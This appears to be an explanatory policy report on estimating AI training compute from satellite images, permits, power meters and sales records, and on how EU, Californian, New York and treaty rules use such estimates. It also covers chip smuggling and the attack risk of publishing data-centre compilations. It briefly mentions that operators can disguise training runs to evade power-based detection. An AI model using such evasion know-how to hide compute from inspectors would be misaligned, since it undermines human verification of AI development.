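Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak performance that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

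Imagine a site with 100,000 H100e, each capable of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A developer uses the whole site for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An outsider wouldn't know any of these inputs exactly, so the table varies them within limits that seem reasonable. It is an illustration and doesn't describe a real site.

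| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (H100e) | 71,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Share of the site used | 25% | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Time | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days | 2.0 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 24 |

The share of the site used for the training run accounts for a factor of four in the estimate's uncertainty, and no image or permit shows that share. Capacity accounts for a factor of two, although the analysts spend most of their effort on it.

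The results fall on both sides of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold lawmakers have used. Using the central values, a run on the whole site would pass the threshold in about 15 days, but a run on less than a sixth of the site would still be below it after 90 days. The estimate shows that whoever used the site could have trained a model above the threshold, but not whether they did.

The true value would be at either end of the range only if every input were off in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. However, the capacity range uses Epoch's factor of 1.4 for IT power, which does not allow for a wrong guess about the chips. The central estimate also assumes 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. For a 16-bit run, it would fall to 3.1 × 10²⁶.

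### How much of a company's computing goes into the final run?

Some companies use their chips much less efficiently than the table assumes. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips but a utilisation of only about 11%, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. At 11%, the imaginary run would come to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the memo's figure seems to cover all of the company's chips, including any running small experiments, so a single large run probably did better.

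Those experiments take up most of the computing that developers devote to research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed what they spent on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used published details of the companies' models to estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went on things such as experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

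Three companies are a small sample, and these are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher. Still, with shares like these, it is hard to infer the size of a run from a company's total capacity. Suppose OpenAI used half its capacity for research in 2025, as Epoch estimates, and a tenth of that half for final runs. Final runs would then have taken 5% of its capacity over the year. That could have been a fifth of its chips for three months or a twentieth of them all year, and the buildings would have looked the same either way.

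A larger fleet also doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run, so extrapolating from new data centers can get even the direction of change wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI.

Reinforcement learning makes the calculation harder still. The model writes many answers to a problem, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so a single run includes both inference and training. Reinforcement learning also uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Across the combined range of 1 to 20%, 90 days of reinforcement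 learning on the imaginary site would come to between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An analyst also has to decide whether to count the inference inside such a run as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two become more alike.

### Working back from the finished model

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by starting from the model instead of the building. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, they can count the operations:

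Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer makes more than one pass through the data, the analyst multiplies by the number of passes. Epoch prefers this method where the details are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

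Sometimes a developer gives the computing time instead. OpenAI reported that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 "V100-days", the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP without using any information about the site.

Where a developer has published neither, Epoch can estimate training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it uses results from models whose training compute is known to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. A developer with better methods or data can get the same score from less compute, so Epoch tries to compare models of similar efficiency. For language models from 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama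 3.

Epoch labels each estimate according to the width of its 90% confidence interval. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative and relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. A factor of 31 in either direction makes the top of the interval nearly a thousand times the bottom, compared with 24 times for the imaginary site.

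These methods still support some useful claims about named models. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models may well have passed it. A developer can also keep a larger run out of the ranking by publishing nothing about it.

Release dates help limit estimates of how long a training run lasted. Suppose a building opens in January and its only user releases a new model in August. Denain and Wu allow about three months between a company's spending on a model and its release, which would put the end of training in May. If the run took place in that building, it lasted at most about four months, though it could have been much shorter. This method doesn't work for unreleased models.

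### Job advertisements and staff moves

Hiring also offers clues. DeepSeek's job advertisement in Ulanqab hinted at a new site but not at its size. Other advertisements could in principle reveal more. A request for experience with a particular chip hints at the hardware, and a sudden demand for reinforcement learning specialists suggests where a company is focusing its research. If several people who have managed very large training runs join the same company within a few months, that company is probably planning one.

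Hiring is more useful for choosing which sites to observe by satellite than for estimating training compute. Companies often hire well before they need people, leave old advertisements online and recruit for several projects at once. A technician who replaces failed chips does the same job whether the chips are used to train a model or to serve customers. Advertisements won't show a run's length, its chip utilisation or its share of the site. Tracking the careers of named people also raises privacy questions that observing physical equipment doesn't.

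### Runs that use several sites

The formula assumes that a run takes place at one site. If a developer spreads the run over several sites, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each and add up the results, and missing a site makes the total too low. Epoch's rule for grouping buildings doesn't identify which sites a run uses, because it counts two campuses 15 kilometres apart as separate data centres even if a developer links them for one run.

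Distance makes such runs more difficult. In the usual form of training, all the chips work through each step together, so the slowest one holds up the rest. *SpaceX Leases Memphis Data Center to Anthropic, Secures Google AI Contracts* cites this kind of trouble as a reason for the lease of Colossus 1. It reports that SpaceX had delays linking the site to its other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the mix of chip generations made it harder to keep the chips in step. If so, the combined capacity of the Colossus sites overstated the largest run the company could carry out. This is one thinly sourced case, though, and other developers may have better networks.

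### What a power meter would add

A fast enough meter on a site's electricity supply could help to show whether the chips are training or serving customers, which photographs can't show. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power consumption rises and falls with each step. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the data centre's consumption jumped by tens of megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Serving customers doesn't produce this shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

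Researchers have tested on real hardware whether power draw reveals the type of work being run, but only on a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

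Nobody is likely to put such a probe on every chip in a data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore asked what a slower meter could detect from the power of a whole facility. They had no access to measurements from a real one, so they simulated the data. The main job was a large training run in some simulations and inference in others, with a few smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background of both.

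The detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a regular rhythm in each. A training run's rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector looks for a sequence of rhythms that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Researchers use the same technique to follow signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. If the rhythm along the best sequence is strong enough, the detector reports training.

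The detector found at least 96% of the training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal, and wrongly reported training in 1% of the recordings without a large run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of the runs when there was no drift but only 23% when the drift was substantial. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% error rate, a site with no large run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day, and the combined test raised three false alarms over 2,000 simulated days without a large run. Operators can sometimes escape detection by disguising a run, but this usually slows the run considerably or requires considerable extra training.

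The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%. Hourly readings or a monthly electricity bill would not show the rhythm at all.

The study's main weakness is that all its power data are simulated. The training part draws on an earlier model that other researchers based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. The error rates could therefore be quite different at an actual site. The detector also responds to any steady rhythm of the right speed, and some large batches of inference or the chips' power controls may produce one.

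Even a perfect power meter would supply only some of the values in the formula. It could show when training started and stopped, which would remove most of the uncertainty about training time. It wouldn't identify the model, distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job from the start of a larger run, or give a reliable count of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computation took place.

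The proposal also depends on access that no outside compiler has. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a verifier, such as an inspector under an international agreement, chooses, installs and owns the meter. Someone other than the AI developer might have to let the inspector in. At Abilene, an inspector might need permission from OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe, or a law that made all three cooperate.

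## How do governments use these estimates, and when do they demand the data instead?

A government can order a developer to hand over the figures that outside analysts estimate. It still needs public signals, because developers may fail to report, smugglers won't report, and foreign states may refuse inspections. Estimates of computing capacity can help officials find developers who fall under a law, enforce export controls on chips, and check whether another country is keeping an agreement.

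### Developers report themselves to Brussels

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can change this threshold as technology improves. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

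Large sites can now reach this threshold within days. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would take about 70 hours with 16-bit training, or 35 hours with 8-bit.

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers normally learn this early, because they allocate chips long before a run starts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify if the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission could learn of a run this way before outsiders have a finished model to test. Its *General FAQ* confirms that the duty also covers open-source models.

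The notification must give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it. One permitted method uses the same formula as the outside analyst, but the developer can leave out the share of the site used because it knows which chips took part. The Commission expects the result to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, while Epoch AI's most reliable class of outside estimates has a margin of a factor of three.

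Developers also know what the chips were doing, which outside observers can't tell from the heat a building gives off. This matters because the Commission counts only some of the work. Pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data all count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the computation for all 100. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of separate reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning) don't count.

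The European Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could therefore cross the threshold without using more chips or more time.

These guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

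### Can an outside estimate count as evidence?

If the Commission "becomes aware" of a systemic-risk model that its developer has not reported, it can designate the model as one. It can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes these alerts as adding to monitoring by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

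To raise an alert, the panel needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model qualifies, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. A published estimate from Epoch AI would seem to meet that standard. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, and it may add information it gathered on its own initiative. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. The office may ask for more information before it decides whether to act or close the file.

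Annex XIII also allows the use of estimates. One of its criteria is the amount of computation used in training, which the Commission may infer from the run's estimated cost, duration or energy consumption. Outside analysts already try to estimate all three.

Whether an estimate is precise enough depends on the model. Suppose Epoch estimates a model's training compute at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Epoch labels the estimate "confident", meaning within a factor of three, the range starts at about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the label is "likely", meaning within a factor of ten, the range starts at 4 × 10²⁴, so the model could be below the threshold. An estimate of a site's capacity is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which model the chips trained or whether the developer offers that model in Europe.

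The Act therefore seems to let regulators open a case based on an outside estimate, but they would probably need the developer's own records to decide it. The AI Office can demand those records, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A designation based only on a public estimate with a tenfold margin of error would be easy to challenge in court.

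A developer that has notified the Commission can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so should not be in the stricter class. The developer must provide the evidence for this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

### California, New York and the lost federal rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawmakers amended it to be close to California's law.

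| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Notice to government of a run's compute | Within two weeks | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
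| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In California, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In New York, large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states ask how developers manage danger, but not how many operations a training run used.

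An official who doubted that a developer was below the threshold would therefore have no notification to check. Outside estimates could help, but they work less well for the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than for the European one of 10²⁵. The imaginary 100,000-H100e site could have produced a run of anywhere from 5.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That whole range is above the European threshold, but part of it is below the American one. The revenue test is much easier to apply, at least for companies that publish accounts.

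The US federal government once planned to collect the compute figures itself. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.

The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and a fast internal network. In 8-bit operations, that is about 50,000 H100e, a quarter of what Epoch estimates for Google's site in Omaha. For sites of that size, the government would have received the figures that Epoch estimates from cooling fans and permits.

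In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce has not adopted it since.

### Tracing diverted chips

The same bureau enforces the export controls on AI chips, and its investigators can use records that researchers can't buy. American exporters must file details of most shipments worth more than $2,500, including the goods, their value and the recipient, and the government keeps these filings confidential. Researchers who use official trade statistics usually have only national totals. A mismatch between those totals, such as the one between what Malaysia and China reported for servers, can reveal a suspicious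 route but doesn't identify a company.

A case from August 2025 shows what individual records add. The US Justice Department charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to prosecutors, export records showed at least 20 shipments from the defendants' company to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors also said the company had apparently received no payments from those forwarders, but had received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one payment of $1 million. Neither set of records looks very suspicious alone, but together they show goods going to one place and payment coming from another. The investigators were therefore also compiling evidence from separate sources, although some of their records were secret.

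Epoch's estimate of the total smuggled to China, 660,000 H100e, can help officials decide how many investigators to hire, though it can't show that a particular trader broke the law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a wider range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and comparing them with the clusters that owners declare. They also suggest monitoring the chip repair trade, which could supply unrecorded chips, and using undercover buyers and sellers inside each country.

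Even a complete sales record shows only who bought a chip, so someone still has to find out where it is, as Nvidia tried to do with the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways of doing this. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them, which needs no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world can send signals to a chip, and its response times limit how far it can be from each server. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, but current chips may not be secure enough to stop someone from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

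### Checking an international agreement

No treaty limits AI training yet, but researchers have drafted several. One draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university laboratories and small companies.

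In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, including that one. They divide the work into preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the permitted size falls.

| Method | Scher and colleagues, for checking another country | Koopmanschap and Barten |
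|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Very useful from 10,000 H100e, some help at 1,000 | Reliable above about 10,000 H100e, may fail below |
| Power analysis | Very useful from 10,000 H100e | Weakens below 10,000 H100e, as similar users multiply |
| Sales records | Very useful down to 16 H100e | Trace most chips to an owner, but may not locate them |
| Human intelligence | Some help down to 16 H100e | Fewer people and fewer traces at small sites |
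| Inspection | Very useful down to 100 H100e, some help at 16 | A way to monitor sites already known |

The agreement on 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 megawatts, is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koopmanschap and Barten built on the earlier draft, and Scher and colleagues' ratings are judgements, not test results. The main evidence is a single experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Finding known data centres doesn't show how many false alarms a search of a whole country would produce. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may sit inside ordinary city buildings.

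A limit near 10 megawatts has a sensible physical basis, though. A site drawing that much power fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside a small building stands out. The chillers at a 1,000 H100e site look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 H100e facility fits in a shipping container.

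Power records become less useful as the search extends to smaller data centres, because there are many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily around the clock, so that pattern alone doesn't identify a data centre.

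Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that each H100e does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would reach the stricter draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Even 1,000 H100e would reach it in about 12 days. Two of the other drafts set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the larger cluster would need more than three years to reach. A treaty with this higher limit could tolerate one or two sites too small to recognise in satellite images, but the stricter draft could not.

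The higher limit has weaknesses too. The negotiators would have to lower it over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Several hidden sites could also share one training run.

All these figures depend on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also tried to use chip sales to set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, and they guess that about a million would remain unexplained after further work, which is too many to reassure a worried government.

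*Mechanisms* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. For known sites, it suggests that the operator keep a register of every job its chips ran, and that inspectors check it by rerunning some of the jobs on computers both sides trust. If the register is accurate, inspectors can show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This would replace the outsider's guess about what share of a site a run used. But those trusted computers don't exist yet, and many of the other technical tools need years of development.

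Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a mistaken estimate could lead a state to sabotage or bomb AI hardware. The treaty would allow this as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors could use satellite and power data to find a building, but the data would be a poor basis for destroying it.

### The calls to pace AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that.

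Public signals could help check some voluntary promises by AI companies. If companies agreed to stop expanding their largest sites, satellite images would show whether construction had stopped. If they agreed to postpone a training run or keep it below a certain size, the images would be almost useless, because they wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. An evaluator inside the company could tell the difference, but a voluntary promise gives a government no right to see what the evaluator finds, and the company can withdraw the promise.

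Countries could start cooperating without inspections. Scher and colleagues sketch an early stage in which the United States and China confidentially tell each other the locations and sizes of their data centres and announce major training runs in advance. Each could compare the other's list with its own satellite images. A large site missing from the list would be a warning sign long before either country agreed to a ban. A false description of a training run would be much harder to detect.

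### Watching and compelling

Officials can usually read a permit or buy a satellite image without any special power over the developer, who doesn't have to cooperate and may never know. Constitutional law limits some kinds of government surveillance, but buying an image that anyone can buy does not normally place a demand on the company whose site it shows. To make a developer hand over its records, officials need a law that authorises the demand and penalises refusal.

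When a government demands data, the developer usually gets rights in return. In the EU, it can see and respond to a draft before the Commission rejects its arguments against the stricter class, and it can read its file. A developer whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a new assessment after six months. People who make estimates from public signals, such as the number of cooling fans at a data center, don't have to give the developer a hearing first.

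Governments that compel data also take on a duty to keep it confidential. The European Commission has committed to protecting trade secrets, confidential business information and public security when it handles the data it collects, as Article 78 of the Act requires. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to similar protection, so a model's name may become public while the developer's compute figure stays confidential. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. It also lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain why.

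Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The agency regularly publishes detailed reports on nuclear programmes, although its staff may not reveal industrial secrets they learn through their work. The treaty's technical body could go further and release detailed information if its director thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A company asked to open its data centre might reasonably worry about that exception.

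These confidentiality duties bind the people who receive the data, but they don't make the underlying fact secret. Suppose a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the Commission, and Epoch has already published an independent estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch can keep its estimate online, but an official who privately told it to add 15% would be disclosing the developer's figure. Members of the scientific panel must also keep what they learn in their work confidential. A member who also worked on a public database could cite that database in an alert, but could not use the AI Office's reply to correct it.

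## Does compiling public signals create a security risk?

A compilation of public signals could show someone who wants to damage a data centre which building matters most, when it will open and what it depends on, whereas a single permit might show only that a shell company plans to install generators in some county. Officials who receive a developer's figures have to protect them, but outside compilers have no such duty and often publish for everyone. Epoch AI, for example, ranks sites by power, estimates opening dates and publishes annotated images. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. Analysts look for the same equipment when they estimate a site's capacity.

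### A test of marginal harm

A compilation can be useful to attackers without making them any more dangerous, if they could easily have found the same facts elsewhere. What matters is the difference it makes:

Marginal harm = expected damage if the compilation is public − expected damage if it is not

Expected damage is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. A compilation can raise the loss without raising the chance of success. For example, an attacker with one drone could use a ranking to pick a 1,000 MW site over a 100 MW one, putting ten times as much capacity at risk.

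A public list of data centers probably makes little difference to a capable state. Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, cites a Financial Times report that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought a Chinese satellite in late 2024 for 250 million yuan, about $37 million. The satellite reportedly photographed American bases before and after Iran struck them in March 2026. A state with such a satellite can find a large building surrounded by chillers without Epoch's help. A public list would save it some work, but not much by a state's standards, since the first version of Cleanview's list took three people most of a summer.

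Someone with no satellite and no training gains more from a free list than a better-equipped actor does, but is less able to act on it. A militia with long-range drones but no intelligence service might gain the most, because it could act on what it learned. But a friendly supplier may already have given it the intelligence it lacked. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites* reports that the US State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of supplying images to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was targeting American forces in the Red Sea.

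How much risk a compilation adds also depends on what it is compared with. If Epoch took its database offline, an attacker could use other lists, so the marginal harm from Epoch's database may be close to zero. Every other compiler could make the same argument, even if all the lists together made attacks easier. A compiler deciding whether to publish can reasonably consider the risk its own list adds, but a legislature considering a rule for all compilers has to compare the risk from all the lists together with the risk if nobody had combined the permits, images and sales figures.

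### Separate datasets and a combined map

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies took maps and other data off their websites for fear that terrorists would use them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US mapping and imagery agency, sponsored *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the research organisation RAND of whether such data were dangerous. The researchers worked through hypothetical attacks to see what an attacker would need to know. They also searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes and offices that published information about places. From these they chose 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive.

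A RAND study of federal geospatial datasets found that fewer than 6% of them, at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, at most six, were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The study found no dataset that an attacker couldn't do without, and it identified more than 300 alternative sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities. It did not rule out that federal data gave attackers some special benefit, so the headline of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), is somewhat firmer than the study itself.

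RAND separated choosing a target from planning an attack on it. Information for choosing a target was abundant, so hiding a location would rarely achieve much. RAND made an exception for location data that reveal a hidden weakness, such as a choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network. Planning an attack could require a building's internal layout and current security practices, which were much harder to find in public. RAND advised agencies to look more closely at any public source that gave such details.

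RAND's percentages describe individual datasets. The study left out new information that an attacker might create by combining data from different sources, although the researchers accepted that this was possible. Its reassuring result therefore doesn't settle whether a compilation is dangerous.

Sean Gorman's doctoral research at George Mason University is better evidence on that point. Using only public material from the internet, he mapped American industries and the fibre-optic cables that connect them, then used mathematical methods to look for critical links. Blumenfeld (2003) described the project in the Washington Post. Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which communication lines ran into it. When he and a colleague used a laptop to show finance executives that a single cable into one office carried the lines of 25 telecommunications providers, the executives suggested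 that the laptop shouldn't leave the building.

Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's head of cyberterrorism policy, said that Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses. The university decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman published the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. Gorman later founded a mapping company, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

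Officials feared that Gorman's map would help terrorists, but there is no sign that it did. The sensitive details stayed private, so no one knows what would have happened if he had published them. The case does show that combining public facts can reveal something important about a system that even the people who depend on it don't know. A year later, RAND made an exception for the kind of choke point Gorman had found.

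A data centre is much easier to see than a buried cable, so a list of AI sites reveals less hidden information. A compilation would be more like Gorman's map if it showed that several sites depended on one substation or one gas pipeline. Cleanview has already identified the two buildings that a 933 MW gas plant in Texas would power.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Amazon's data centres in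 both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

Iran continued to threaten the industry, warning that other American technology giants could be next, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). In July the Revolutionary Guard claimed that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

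The strikes show that a state may treat data centres as targets. It is not publicly known whether a public compilation helped, because the main published accounts of the attack don't mention one and Iran hasn't explained how it found the buildings. Amazon doesn't usually disclose exactly how many data centres it runs, but Iran still damaged three of them. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such buildings are hard to hide.

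Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted work for the American military there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. American Security Project instead describes the aim as finding out whether Amazon hosted such work. Gorman, by then the head of another company and an Air Force contractor, said sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractor data might have been affected. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

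In a war, naming a site's tenant may be riskier than publishing its power capacity. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft and Google more often lease space from local operators in the region, which makes them less obvious targets than Amazon. Identifying them as tenants could remove some of that protection. A wrong guess could draw an attack to a building the supposed tenant never used. Epoch marks uncertain tenants as speculative, but an attacker may ignore that label.

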